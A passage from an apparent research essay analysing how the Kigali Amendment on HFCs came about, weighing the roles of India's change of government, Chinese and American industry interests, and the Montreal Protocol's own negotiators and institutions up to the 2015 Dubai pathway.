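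India's delegates discussed terms once the informal talks began. They wanted developed countries to pay the full cost of replacing HFCs, because Indian industry would not convert if the Fund covered only the extra cost of compliance, as it usually did. A dispute that week gave them reason to distrust the Fund. India and Argentina were seeking money for closing HCFC plants early, including "swing plants", which can make both CFCs and HCFCs. According to UNEP's official report of the meeting, they were told that swing plants qualified only for closure payments, and that the Fund's April agreement with China had excluded a swing plant that had already received compensation. The parties could not agree, and India's delegate announced that he would take the claim to the secretariat under the treaty's non-compliance procedure.

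The meeting ended without a contact group on the amendments. The parties revived the informal discussion group from June, agreed to hold a workshop on HFCs in 2014, and ordered a study from the treaty's technical panel. Down To Earth reports that because India objected to any explicit discussion of HFCs, other delegates raised the subject in contact groups on other items. One of those groups drafted the terms of the study, which cover the cost of avoiding substitutes with a high warming effect and so include HFCs without naming them.

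India held the same position at the UN climate conference in Warsaw the following month. Its environment minister, Jayanthi Natarajan, called the idea of moving HFCs to the Montreal Protocol "honestly beyond me", according to University of Texas' *India Rejects US/EU Plan to Reduce HFCs Under Montreal* (2013). India Environment Portal's *India Manages to Keep HFCs out of Climate Talks* reports that Stern, who was there too, accused some countries of "standing on ceremony" and pointed out that the Montreal Protocol also treats rich and poor countries differently.

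### Why Singh's signature did not bind his delegation

India's Cabinet had decided in 2012 against moving HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, and made this one of the limits on what Indian negotiators could accept in climate talks. According to The Hindu, Singh's office approved the G20 text without the environment ministry's knowledge. Montek Singh Ahluwalia, deputy chairman of the Planning Commission, had represented the prime minister in preparing it. India's delegates went to Bangkok with a Cabinet decision that conflicted with two statements by their prime minister, and they followed the Cabinet decision.

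The foreign and environment ministries raised the familiar objection about patents. They warned that the substitutes could cost up to 20 times as much and that some had not been tested for safety. They also worried about the armed forces, which used the existing coolants in submarines and aircraft.

Their larger worry was who would pay. The ministries preferred the climate convention because, as The Hindu explained the government's view, it required developed countries to pay the full cost of new technology, including patents, while the Montreal Protocol covered only part of it. Arunabha Ghosh, who heads the Council on Energy, Environment and Water, an Indian research group, disagreed in an article published during the Bangkok meeting. In the passages that NRDC quotes, he argued that the climate convention "has failed to deliver any significant funds" and that India was more likely to be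 paid through the Protocol. By then donors had pledged more than $3.11 billion to the Protocol's Multilateral Fund since its creation.

Singh could not easily overrule his ministries. Yang explains that an Indian prime minister needs a Cabinet majority for such a deal, and that the environment ministry cannot enforce rules against strong opposition from industry. Corruption scandals had also left the government unable to make substantive policy near the end of its term. Following a 2019 account by Ghosh, Yang treats the joint statement as symbolic because the environment ministry in particular wanted to keep a hard line. An opinion article in The Hindu complained that the government had made no effort, in an election season, to explain why it was going along with the American initiative.

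Other Indian commentators thought the refusal was the mistake. The business newspaper Mint, which NRDC also quotes, wrote that "reneging on a commitment is not a strategy at all". On the task force, at least, the text Singh had signed was loose enough for his delegates to deny breaking it. Their attempt to delete the agenda item is harder to reconcile with his support for using the Protocol's institutions.

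### The statements under Modi

Narendra Modi became prime minister in May 2014 after promising jobs and growth, and he concentrated power in his own office. According to Yang, the US Department of Energy soon approached the new government with an agenda that included cooling, and that July the two sides added HFCs to their Strategic Dialogue, a meeting of ministers. John Kerry co-chaired the talks and met Modi afterwards.

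Yang also reports that in talks with India's power ministry, US negotiators linked possible investment in the power sector to an agreement on climate change. This is the most specific inducement in the accounts of India's change of position, but Yang does not name a project or a sum. The offer was tied to climate policy in general, so it is unclear how much of it depended on HFCs.

Obama and Modi issued their first joint statement on HFCs in September 2014. Mahapatra's *Modi-Obama Statement on HFCs* quotes them as recognising "the need to use the institutions and expertise of the Montreal Protocol" to reduce HFC production and consumption. A year earlier, the Protocol had been one of several approaches for the task force to discuss. The two leaders also pledged to "urgently arrange" a meeting of the task force before the next treaty talks, which suggests it had made little progress since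 Singh promised to convene it immediately.

Indian journalists disagreed about how much had changed. Eco-Business' *India agrees to US demand to discuss cut in climate-damaging HFCs* argued that the statement was in line with India's existing position, because governments would still report and account for HFCs under the climate convention. Down To Earth's *India might agree to discuss HFCs under Montreal Protocol* suggested that India might now accept a contact group, and called that a departure. The second reading is more convincing because the statement's recognition of a "need" to use the Protocol was new. The clause on reporting and accounting was not evidence that India's position was unchanged, since every leaders' text since Sunnylands had contained a similar one.

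India's conduct at the next meeting, MOP 26 in Paris in November 2014, also supports that reading. Its delegates kept quiet, Sethi reported in *Refrigerant gases, climate change and India* for the newspaper Business Standard. Other developing countries still delayed formal talks. India had led the resistance in Bangkok, but after it changed its position, the consensus rule allowed the remaining opponents to keep resisting without it.

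On 25 January 2015 Obama and Modi agreed to make "concrete progress in the Montreal Protocol this year", as quoted in IGSD's *Obama, Modi Agree to “Concrete Progress This Year” to Reduce HFCs* (2015). The leaders now had a deadline, but they had not defined what would count as progress. That April, India submitted its own amendment proposal.

The last of these commitments came during Modi's visit to the White House on 7 June 2016. *India, United States pledge joint action on Paris Agreement and HFCs* (2016), a statement by the Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group, summarises it as a pledge "to work to adopt an agreement this year" under the Montreal Protocol. Modi accepted a firmer date for the HFC deal than for the Paris climate agreement, which he did not promise to join by the end of 2016. Obama and Xi had set the same target for HFCs ten weeks earlier.

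In under three years, India's leaders went from convening a group to discuss the Protocol to working for an agreement under it within the year. The Cabinet had ruled out the move in 2012 but later approved the position India took at Kigali, as PMIndia's *Cabinet approves the negotiating position adopted by the Government* records.

### Why India moved

The timing suggests that India shifted because its government changed. China had changed its position in June 2013, and Biden, Stern and Obama had all pressed India that summer and autumn, yet Indian delegates conceded almost nothing in Bangkok. India shifted within about four months of Modi taking office. Modi had centralised power, so he could make his ministries follow a joint statement, which Singh had been unable to do. But he could have used the same authority to defend the old position, so it better explains why the new policy held than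 why he chose it.

US offers may have been one of India's motives. The July talks on power-sector investment preceded the September statement, and energy supply mattered to a government elected on a promise of growth. The evidence for this explanation is that sequence and a brief report by Yang, who does not say whether any money followed. The explanation does fit the failure of 2013 well, because reports from that year describe American demands and warnings but give little sign of offers in return.

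In Yang's account, foreign pressure did less to change minds in India than the fear of losing out on markets, technology and financial assistance. One interviewee said India's side felt "betrayed" when China, its long-standing partner in the talks, changed position. If China and the United States settled the terms, Chinese companies could be the first to sell the new equipment, and China could be the first to receive money from the Fund.

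The interview evidence that India feared being left out by the US and China is thin. Yang cites two interviews, and elsewhere identifies one interviewee as a Chinese scientist, who could report the mood in India only from outside. Both took place between 2017 and 2019, after the amendment had passed. Articles from 2013 are better evidence. Ghosh warned during the Bangkok meeting that if India refused to talk about HFCs, "Only China and U.S win in that case". Another commentator, Shende, whom Yang quotes, wrote that year that reluctance could leave India "on the sidelines" while the other two developed a special relationship. So people in India did have this fear at the time. Singh's government heard the warnings and still refused, which is why Yang, too, dates the real change to Modi's arrival.

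According to Ghosh's 2019 account, as Yang reports it, China may have influenced India's decision to accept regulation under the Protocol, but India worked out when and how to cut HFCs in consultation with its own companies and research groups. That would explain why India accepted the amendment at Kigali on a later timetable than China's.

The most likely explanation is that India moved because it feared falling behind China, and that Modi was able to act on this fear where Singh was not. American offers may have brought the decision forward. If this explanation is right, Sunnylands did affect India, but by adding to a commercial threat. Its supporters had expected India to give in because it would be alone in the meetings, but in Bangkok a dozen other governments also refused a contact group. The commercial threat did not come only from the presidents' agreement, since most of China's large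 producers had begun working with foreign companies on newer coolants before the two leaders met.

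## The case that industry and domestic politics decided

If Chinese companies were already preparing for a world without HFCs, Obama and Xi may only have signed what China's economy had made acceptable. On this view, leaders can choose when to make a deal, but companies and other domestic groups determine what it can contain. Yang makes the fullest case for this view in trying to explain why China and India accepted different schedules at Kigali after years of resisting HFC limits together.

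### Yang's study and its model

Yang observed plenaries, contact groups and side events at the treaty's meetings from 2017 to 2019, and interviewed delegates, technical experts, campaigners and company representatives. Most of their organisations had followed the HFC talks from beginning to end. To judge which domestic groups had influence, Yang compared the baselines, freeze years and cuts each group wanted with those its government proposed or accepted. The closer the match, the more influence Yang attributes to the group. The method is reasonable but imperfect, because a government can reach the same position as an industry for its own reasons.

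The explanation has two variables, where an industry sells its goods and what political system its country has. An exporter has to meet its foreign customers' standards whatever its own government does, so it has reason to adapt early. A company that sells at home can ignore foreign rules until its own government adopts them. In a democracy, companies, researchers and campaigners can all press the government, which tends to settle on a position somewhere between theirs. An authoritarian government listens to fewer groups and can go further than any of them would like. Combining the two variables gives four types of developing country.

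| | Industry mainly exports | Industry mainly sells at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracy** | "Reformer": industry accepts international rules and the government does not stand in the way | "Reluctant complier": opposes rules at first but can change (India) |
| **Authoritarian system** | "Unpredictable speedster": the government may go further than its own industry (China) | "Resister": neither industry nor government has a reason to accept |

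China and India differ on both variables, so comparing them cannot show which mattered more. The Gulf monarchies held out longest, but their objection about hot climates would have given them a reason to resist under any political system.

### China's exporters

China was the world's largest exporter of air conditioners and refrigerators. Most Chinese households that wanted these appliances had them by 2008 in cities and by 2012 in the countryside, so manufacturers such as Gree, Midea and Haier looked to richer markets abroad. Figures that Down To Earth published after Kigali support this part of the argument. China made 60 per cent of the world's HFCs but used only 25 per cent, which implies that it exported more than half of its output. India accounted for less than 3 per cent of both production and use. This casts doubt on Yang's description of India as the second-largest producer, but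 it is consistent with an industry serving its home market.

China's foreign markets were becoming less open to HFCs. In 2010 the European Union proposed to stop accepting the carbon credits that Chinese plants earned for destroying HFC-23, and in 2011 it banned HFC-134a, the usual coolant in car air conditioning, from new car models. The financial crisis had cut foreign demand, and Chinese producers were undercutting one another on price. Yang argues that these pressures drove them towards foreign companies, which had the patents and distribution networks.

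In 2010 Changshu 3F Zhonghao announced a production line to make 3,000 tonnes of HFO-1234yf for DuPont. HFO-1234yf is the main replacement for HFC-134a in cars. Juhua agreed in 2012 to make HFC-152a with Honeywell. That October, Sinochem Lantian and Honeywell started a joint venture to make HFC-245fa, which is used in insulating foam, and later a newer foaming agent. Two months later the French company Arkema bought 5 per cent of Changshu 3F. Three joint ventures had started production by the time of the Kigali meeting.

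These deals are weaker evidence than they appear. HFC-152a and HFC-245fa are themselves HFCs, although HFC-152a has a small warming effect. Researchers at Peking University recommended in January 2013 that China avoid introducing HFC-245fa. Arkema bought only a minority stake. Of the four deals, only the DuPont line was devoted to a coolant that replaces HFCs.

Sinochem Lantian was also among the state-owned companies lobbying against an amendment. According to Hart, it dominated the Chinese market for HFC-134a, and its net profits from that gas and similar products rose 48 per cent between 2010 and 2011. It was still building HFC plants, which it could not convert to make anything else. Chinese industry representatives at the treaty's July 2012 meeting formally objected to any consideration of a phase-down, three months before Sinochem Lantian's venture with Honeywell. The company probably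 wanted a phase-down to come late, but also wanted something to sell if one came early. Hart expected Chinese producers to keep stalling until they could compete with DuPont, Honeywell and Daikin, a Japanese company that also made substitutes.

The appliance makers had opposed regulation too, but they adapted more thoroughly. Many skipped HFCs and converted production lines from HCFCs to propane, which needs no patent licence. Yang reports that they obtained $53.5 million from the Multilateral Fund between 2011 and 2013 and spent most of it on such conversions. By 2015 their factories could build four to five million propane air conditioners a year. That figure is capacity rather than sales, and Yang notes that the companies invested before they had made a profit. Some of the planned replacements were less ambitious. In early 2013 China's environment ministry contracted four companies to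 eliminate 2,858 tonnes of HCFCs, and HFC-32, which has a medium warming effect, was to replace 59 per cent of that amount.

The propane lines are still the best evidence that Chinese industry moved before the presidents did, because companies began converting them about two years before Sunnylands. They are weaker evidence that domestic interests alone explain the change, since the treaty's own fund helped pay for them.

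### India's home market

India's producers had less reason to change. Five companies dominated the sector, only three of them made these gases, and they protected their margins by limiting competition. In February 2011 Indian industry associations told a workshop with American officials that HFCs were the only feasible replacement for HCFCs and that companies could not afford repeated conversions.

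SRF, the largest producer, then committed itself further to HFCs. On 31 March 2014 it commissioned a plant at Dahej, in Gujarat, that could make 12,500 tonnes of HFC-134a and HFC-125 a year, according to Business Standard's *SRF commissions five projects in Dahej*. Its older plant could make 4,500 tonnes. Yang bases the statement that SRF tripled its capacity on these figures, but the company did not intend to use all of that capacity. Emkay's *Q1FY15 Conference Call Transcription* (2014) records SRF's chief financial officer, Rajendra Prasad, telling investors in August that he expected to make 10,000 tonnes of HFC-134a across both sites. The Dahej plant opened two months before Modi took office, so his government inherited an industry whose leading company needed years of HFC sales to recover its investment.

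Prasad said SRF's exports of HFC-134a were "nothing much right now". This supports Yang's description of the sector, but SRF intended to export more. The United States was moving to impose anti-dumping duties on Chinese HFC-134a, and Prasad thought SRF was the only credible alternative supplier at a competitive price. American buyers had already visited its plants and tested the gas. The US International Trade Commission set back his hopes in November by ruling that the Chinese imports did not harm American industry. ACHR News' *ITC Rules That Imports of R-134a from China Do Not Harm* (2014) reports that the Commerce Department had proposed duties of about 280 per cent.

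SRF's plans complicate the idea that exporting makes companies more willing to accept regulation. It wanted to export HFCs themselves to a country that used 37 per cent of the world's supply. Exporting gives a company a reason to change its product only if its foreign customers are about to change what they use, as European carmakers were.

European policy had also hurt SRF. In its results for the year to March 2014, SRF (2014) attributed part of a fall in earnings to the loss of carbon-credit income after the European Union changed its rules. Chinese producers lost the same income, and Yang counts that loss among their reasons to diversify. SRF, by contrast, went ahead with its HFC plant, which fits Yang's argument that a growing home market protected Indian producers from pressure abroad.

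Indian appliance makers were more varied. Foreign companies held over half the market for room air conditioners, and in February 2013 Daikin announced that it would sell models using HFC-32 in India. Godrej and Boyce, an Indian manufacturer, was making propane air conditioners with German support. The chemical producers waited until March 2016, when Navin Fluorine agreed to make HFO-1234yf with Honeywell. A month later, SRF announced a pilot plant for the same gas using its own technology, and linked the project to Modi's "Make in India" campaign.

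India accepted regulation under the Protocol in September 2014 and proposed its own amendment in April 2015, so its government moved before its chemical producers did. The producers' interests can help explain why India asked for late dates, but not why the government stopped refusing to negotiate.

### Who influenced India's position

The environment ministry's ozone office held at least two consultations a year with companies, other ministries, UN agencies and research groups. In 2015, RAMA, the refrigeration and air-conditioning manufacturers' association, asked the government to insist on late dates and full payment of conversion costs, because it had no solution for most products. Foam manufacturers were more willing to change if the government provided guidance and demonstration projects.

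Research groups challenged the industry's figures. Shortly before Kigali, Ghosh's Council on Energy, Environment and Water (CEEW) estimated that HFO-1234yf would eventually cost three times as much as HFC-134a, while the industry estimated seven to eight times. The Centre for Science and Environment (CSE), a campaigning research group in Delhi, wanted a faster phase-down based on natural coolants such as propane. NRDC's *Mixed Signals and Missed Opportunities* records that in October 2013, while Indian delegates in Bangkok were refusing a contact group, CSE urged the government to accept one. India first proposed to freeze its HFC use in 2031 and eventually accepted 2028. Yang interprets this as a middle position between industry and the research groups.

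However, the research groups did not all want faster action. CEEW backed India's opening proposal, and The Energy and Resources Institute, another Delhi research organisation, supported the 2031 freeze. The summary of *Making Sense on Its Own Terms* (Ghosh, 2019) cites a 2016 study that estimated an early freeze would cost nearly three times as much as one after 2030. A manufacturer arguing for delay could have used that estimate as readily as a campaigner. The research may have mainly given the government numbers to use in negotiations. Ghosh and a colleague argued in The Hindu that research and consultation had turned an unwilling India into an active negotiator, though they were partly judging their own organisation's work.

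India's open political system gave American campaigners, as well as Indian companies, a way to influence its position. Yang counts 16 side events and publications concerning India at the treaty's meetings from 2014 to 2016, against four for China, and takes the difference as a sign of India's more open politics. Six of the 16 involved IGSD or NRDC, both based in the United States. NRDC also took part in consultations inside India. After one of John Kerry's visits to Delhi, it gave a presentation with The Energy and Resources Institute at a meeting the environment ministry held with industry.

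### An earlier freeze than Chinese industry wanted

Yang's evidence on China poses a problem for the view that industry decided the outcome. Chinese research bodies and industry associations produced five reports on HFCs between 2013 and 2016. Yang concludes that industries accounting for 71 per cent of HFCs by volume wanted a freeze between 2027 and 2029, or at least after 2024, but China accepted a 2024 freeze at Kigali.

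The reports differ in how far they support this conclusion. The 2015 home-appliance report treated a peak in 2027 as the most practical outcome. The chemical producers' report came out in June 2016, four months before Kigali. Yang writes that it favoured India's proposed freeze year, 2031, but a table in the same study lists it as favouring India's baseline years instead. Either way, the producers' position was much less ambitious than their government's. The 2014 commercial-cooling report came closest to the eventual deal. Its most ambitious scenario had HFC use peaking before 2024 and falling 10 per cent by 2029, almost exactly what China accepted. But Yang describes that scenario as the most China could do, and the report warned that it would be very costly if the market grew quickly.

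These documents are also an imperfect guide to what companies wanted. They mostly model emissions, and three of the five do not discuss the proposals then under consideration. None of the industry associations' reports estimates what a phase-down would cost. According to Yang, this is because companies knew such estimates would not change the government's mind. Indian companies, by contrast, made cost their main argument.

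Chinese experts had not expected the 2013 decision either. No one had told companies or scientists that the government was ready to negotiate, and they had not agreed among themselves on when or how to control HFCs. A Chinese scientist who had worked closely on the treaty told Yang that people had expected a change at some point, though not "so soon and in such radical form". Another interviewee said that "economics sometimes has to submit to politics". In later talks on schedules, Chinese delegates surprised their own experts again by showing no attachment to any particular timetable.

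Yang's model allows for this, since an authoritarian government can go further than its industry. But that freedom does not explain why Beijing moved faster, because the same political system had let the chemical companies' objections stand from 2009 to 2013. Leaders' diplomacy is an obvious possible explanation, particularly for the 2024 date. Three months after the producers' report, Xi agreed with Obama to seek an early freeze and more funding for developing countries. The timing suggests that diplomacy mattered, but Beijing may also have had its own climate reasons, since the industry associations all assumed in their reports that China would cap its greenhouse gas emissions by 2030.

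Defenders of the domestic explanation can reply that China's planning agency, the NDRC, was already warning chemical companies of coming controls months before Sunnylands. In early 2013 it also suggested that national emissions might peak by 2025 and planned a cap from 2016. On this reading, the timing and form of the presidents' agreement surprised companies more than its direction did. The scientist told Yang roughly the same thing.

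The reply is persuasive about the direction of policy, but the evidence for the warnings is weaker than it appears. Yang's account of them closely follows the wording of Hart, who relied on Chinese chemical-industry experts, so it should not count as independent confirmation. Hart also wrote in June 2013 that the warnings had come "in recent months". Kerry had raised HFCs in Beijing that April, so at least some of the warnings could have been preparation for a deal with Washington. A warning to prepare for controls also leaves open which treaty should impose them, and when. Domestic policy explains why Beijing could accept a phase-down, but diplomacy may still have influenced the choice of June 2013 and of a 2024 freeze.

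### American and European producers

American chemical companies had a clearer interest in an amendment than Chinese ones because they owned many of the substitutes. Honeywell and several others began research on coolants with less warming effect in the early 2000s, when HFCs were still spreading, according to Tabuchi and Hakim's *Chemical industry joins fight against climate change*, a New York Times article published just after Kigali. Honeywell spent $900 million on its programme. It set up production of HFO-1234yf near Shanghai in 2012 and later near Tokyo, and was about to open its largest plant in Louisiana. David Doniger of NRDC told the newspaper that the companies had learned that "without a rule change, their new products couldn't compete".

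The patents made a worldwide rule even more valuable. Down To Earth cites a CSE analysis that found no company could make, sell or use HFOs without a licence from Honeywell or DuPont. The magazine expected the two companies to earn billions of dollars and considered this one of the main reasons the US had pushed for an amendment.

Tabuchi and Hakim rank Honeywell and DuPont "among the most active backers" of the Kigali deal. The companies also had access to the White House. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Beyond Words* (2023) lists Honeywell, Arkema, Daikin and Chemours (created from DuPont's coolant business) among the participants in meetings on voluntary HFC commitments in 2014 and 2015. Equipment makers such as Carrier and users such as Coca-Cola and Target also took part. Paula Tejón Carbajal of Greenpeace complained that the outcome was "being dictated by the industry". Some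 observers quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some chemical companies joined the fight against climate change* thought the agreement would have been impossible without the chemical companies.

This does not show that the companies originated the policy. Mauritius and Micronesia, which had no HFO patents to protect, made the first proposal. Doniger thought environmental groups and companies wanted the same rule for different reasons. But the companies' support spared the Obama administration the kind of fight that oil companies had put up against other climate measures, and it helps explain why Washington resubmitted its proposal year after year.

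It explains China's consent less well. China and India were wary of an arrangement that profited Honeywell and DuPont, and Tabuchi and Hakim attribute much of the resistance to fears that Chinese and Indian manufacturers would be shut out. Beijing responded partly by favouring other substitutes. In 2013 the environment ministry set up a task force to list recommended replacements for HCFCs. Of the 12 on its first draft, 11 were natural substances. A second draft added two HFOs for foam but still left out HFO-1234yf, according to Yang. China could thus support a phase-down without promising the American companies its market.

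European producers had a different mix of interests. Nordic governments took the first measures against HFCs in the early 2000s, and European Union rules followed. Rabe (2026) writes in *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* that the success of these measures encouraged European research on both synthetic and natural coolants, for domestic use and export. By 2020 more than 26,000 European supermarkets had replaced HFCs in their refrigeration, compared with about 600 in the United States. The Intercept (2018) reports that makers of natural coolants and makers of HFOs agreed that HFCs should go but competed over what should replace them.

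American companies continued to support the amendment after the leaders who had negotiated it left office. Axios' *Industry to Trump* describes efforts to keep the policy by the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, the trade group that represents Honeywell and Arkema. In 2017 the group's head took care to distinguish the ozone treaty from the Paris agreement, which Trump was abandoning. At a US Environmental Protection Agency meeting, HFC producers and users supported ratification almost unanimously, according to NRDC's *HFC Phasedown Is Good for the Climate & Good for Business*. They feared losing sales to foreign competitors and having to follow different rules in each state. In 2020 Trump signed a law to phase down HFCs, and in 2022 the Senate approved the amendment.

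That support has limits. Under Trump's second administration, Congress has stopped paying into the Multilateral Fund, and Rabe expected federal regulators to delay parts of the HFC law during 2026. But as of April 2026, Trump had not begun to withdraw from the amendment, and Congress had made no formal attempt to repeal the law. Rabe attributes this partly to continued industry backing. Companies give that backing partly because they fear losing access to foreign markets if the United States fails to comply with the treaty.

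### Regulation also changed what companies wanted

Scholars of the earlier ozone talks argue that treaties shaped business interests as well as following them. Falkner (2005) describes how DuPont and the British company ICI first opposed and then supported binding rules on CFCs. The race to sell substitutes came after the 1987 treaty. Chatham House's *A Global Response to HFCs* urges a phase-down on the same grounds, arguing that the Montreal Protocol and its later amendments had produced substitutes much faster than anyone expected because companies could be certain that the old chemicals would be phased out.

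Kelsey (2021), in *International Ozone Negotiations and the Green Spiral*, calls this process a green spiral. An early rule leads some companies to invest in complying with it. Those companies then have an interest in stricter or wider rules, which makes the next agreement easier to reach and prompts further investment. This fits the HFC record better than an explanation based on industry or government alone. European rules on car air conditioning created customers for HFO-1234yf, DuPont and Honeywell arranged to make it in China, and the Multilateral Fund's payments for replacing HCFCs gave Chinese appliance makers propane lines that they wanted to fill. The European rules and the Fund's payments were in place by 2011, two years before Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands.

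## The case that the treaty's own negotiators decided

The Multilateral Fund, which helped Chinese manufacturers pay for those propane lines, is one of the ozone treaty's own institutions. A third explanation of the Kigali Amendment credits these institutions, including a small secretariat, along with delegates who had met for years and a group of mostly small and middle-sized states that kept asking for an amendment. The best evidence for this explanation is that Mauritius and Micronesia made their proposal four years before Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands, and that the parties kept bargaining for more than three years after that meeting.

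Many delegates, who call themselves the "ozone family", saw it this way too. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016) quotes one who attributed the agreement to the "extreme perseverance" of a few negotiators from developed and developing countries. But the delegates were praising their own colleagues after a night without sleep, so the records of the earlier meetings are better evidence.

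### From discussion groups to a workshop

After MOP 25 the parties kept discussing HFCs in informal meetings, which the opponents tolerated because nobody could draft an amendment there. At MOP 26 in Paris, in November 2014, the parties could at least agree on what to examine. They scheduled a two-day workshop and an extra session of the working group for the following year, with particular attention to hot climates, safety and energy efficiency. This agenda suited the sceptics, since the Gulf states had been raising the problem of heat since 2009. The parties also agreed to replenish the Fund with $507.5 million for 2015 to 2017, up from $450 million for the previous three years.

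At the workshop, which opened in Bangkok on 20 April 2015, experts went through the uses of HFCs one at a time (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Workshop on Hydrofluorocarbon Management and 35th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group*, 2015). Their reports showed that whether a substitute was available and worked in the heat depended on the equipment, whereas opponents had long argued in general terms that substitutes did not exist or did not work in the heat. Juergen Goeller of Carrier reported that supermarkets in southern Europe already used cooling systems based on carbon dioxide. Predrag Hrnjak of the University of Illinois found that HFO-1234yf worked best in car air conditioners at higher temperatures. But Alaa Olama, an Egyptian consultant, pointed out that manufacturers were still developing large air conditioners with low-warming coolants, and that hot countries could not yet buy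 them.

After two days of this, heat was a weaker argument for rejecting controls altogether and a stronger one for exempting certain equipment, as several developing countries requested that November.

Over the next three days, the working group discussed how to proceed on the basis of a paper by Senegal and Zimbabwe, according to IISD. *African Group Spurs Progress towards Global Agreement on HFCs*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), credits the African Group, "a strong voice", with overcoming a minority of opponents, and names Pakistan and Saudi Arabia among those opponents. But EIA also attributes the new energy in the talks partly to India's proposal, which had arrived just before the meeting.

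Sawant (2015), in *Climate of change in Bangkok*, called the result a breakthrough, though its terms were modest. The parties agreed to keep working informally between meetings, "with a view to" setting up a contact group in July, and attached a list of 19 challenges to address.

### The fight over a mandate

A contact group needs terms of reference, and the parties argued over these from April 2015. Patrick McInerney of Australia and Rafael Da Soler of Brazil led the informal talks, in Vienna in June and at the working group's next session in Paris in July. Brazil had opposed a contact group at MOP 25. The Paris talks ran from Monday until after ten o'clock on Friday night and left three points open, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *36th Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (2015). Down To Earth's *Five reasons to believe the HFC talks are headed in the right direction*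 dismissed the draft that the parties had brought from Vienna as "at best superficial rhetoric", though it also judged an amendment inevitable.

Delegates in the plenary meanwhile disagreed about whether they could discuss the amendment proposals before the informal talks had finished. Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Iraq, Lebanon, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia, Togo, Uruguay and Venezuela wanted to wait. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists neither China nor India among them. The European Union, the United States, Chile, Colombia and Senegal opposed waiting. At the co-chair's request, delegates spent much of the week questioning the sponsors about baselines, costs, patents and the climate convention, even though the parties had not yet agreed on a group to negotiate the proposals.

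There were now four proposals, backed by a total of 40 countries: the three North American countries, India, the European Union's 28 members, and eight island states. The European Union had designed its proposal for governments that were willing to start but unsure how fast they could go. Developing countries would freeze their combined use of HFCs and HCFCs in 2019, and the parties would settle the later cuts in 2020, when they knew more about the substitutes. The island states' proposal matched the first three years of HFC cuts to countries' existing plans for phasing out HCFCs, so that one plan could cover both. The island states also wanted the Fund to support energy efficiency.

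Micronesia's delegate suggested combining elements of all four proposals into one amendment. Samoa asked for a consolidated text, with support from Kenya, Senegal, the Maldives, Chile, Colombia, Georgia and Australia. By July 2016 the parties had a consolidated draft.

The secretariat also helped frame a deal. Its head, Tina Birmpili, opened the Paris session by listing points on which she thought delegates already agreed: the Multilateral Fund should pay for HFC controls, countries should have flexibility in carrying them out, and exemptions might be necessary where no affordable or workable substitute existed. Less than four months later, the parties endorsed all three ideas in Dubai. Birmpili may have been reporting a consensus rather than creating one, but she described possible answers on money and technology, which the leaders' statements had mostly just named as issues to consider.

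The working group resumed in Dubai on 29 October 2015 to finish the mandate. *Resumed OEWG 36 Highlights* (Lenhart, Louw and Ripley, 2015) reports that by Friday morning delegates had agreed on the introductory text and had only finance left to settle. *Agreement on a mandate for contact group reached in Open-ended Working Group* (Centre for Science and Environment, 2015) describes the informal talks as mainly about money. A small group worked on the remaining text after lunch, and that evening the plenary accepted the mandate without objection.

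The mandate gave something to each side. Its title referred to "the feasibility and ways of managing HFCs", which did not commit anyone to an amendment. Nothing would be agreed until everything was agreed, so a government could discuss terms without conceding that HFCs belonged under the treaty. Parties would first resolve a list of challenges and only then take up the proposals, but supporters now had a written commitment to that second step. Developed countries also promised additional money if developing countries accepted obligations.

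The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *HFCs Finally On The Montreal Protocol Agenda* (2015) was not quite right to announce that formal discussions of an amendment had begun "for the first time", because contact groups had discussed HFCs in 2009 and 2010. In 2015, unlike in those earlier years, every party had accepted a mandate that led to the proposals.

### The Dubai pathway

MOP 27 opened in Dubai on Sunday 1 November 2015 and set up the contact group the same day. McInerney and China's Xia Yingxian led it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 27* (2015) reports that developing countries insisted on airing their complaints first. Some felt misled, because the phase-out of HCFCs had pushed their companies into HFCs and now those companies had to change again. Others complained that the Fund paid too little and restricted their choice of technology. "This is about trust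 building", one delegate said. Some supporters suspected delay, especially when a few governments resisted even a simple list of the ideas under discussion.

By Monday evening many developing countries were tired of the complaints too, and on Tuesday the developed countries brought offers. Informal talks on Wednesday evening brought the two sides close to agreement on flexibility and on money for companies that had already converted once. But on the last day one developing country, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name, opposed the draft decision. Delegates needed about fifteen hours of informal talks and a series of concessions to win it over. The meeting closed at 2:41 on Friday morning.

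The parties had adopted the Dubai pathway, a plan to work "to an HFC amendment in 2016" (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXVII/1*). They agreed to hold extra meetings that year, including an extraordinary Meeting of the Parties, and to keep all four proposals on the agenda. The table lists the challenges they had to resolve first alongside what they endorsed in Dubai.

| Challenge | What the parties endorsed in November 2015 |
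|---|---|
| Who pays | The Multilateral Fund remains the channel, and developed countries add money if developing countries accept obligations |
| Companies that switched to HFCs to replace CFCs or HCFCs | They can apply to the Fund again on the same terms as companies converting for the first time |
| National choice | Each developing country chooses its own sectors, technologies and strategy, and the Fund must respect this |
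| Skills and administration | The Fund supports training, licensing, reporting, demonstration projects and national plans |
| Very hot climates | An exemption is necessary, on terms still to be negotiated |
| Conversion costs, patents and technology transfer | No solution yet; more progress needed |
| Overlap with the HCFC phase-out, trade with non-parties, the climate convention | Further discussion |

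The promise on repeat conversions addressed a specific grievance by saying that a company that had followed the treaty's earlier advice would not have to pay for the next change alone. The funding promise was less generous than it looked, because it specified no amount and took effect only if there was an amendment. Developing countries got these commitments without accepting a limit on HFCs, and the amendment's supporters got a target date in exchange.

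The US delegate proposed a scaled-back "Dubai amendment" that week, with the remaining provisions to follow in 2016. Micronesia also asked for an amendment at the meeting. Its fallback was a plan for negotiations in 2016, and Greg Hunt, Australia's environment minister, likewise urged a "Dubai roadmap", as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2015) reports. Despite Obama's joint statements with Xi and Modi, the United States did not get its preferred outcome in Dubai. The parties adopted the slower plan of negotiating in 2016, which the sceptics could accept.

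### The exemption for hot countries

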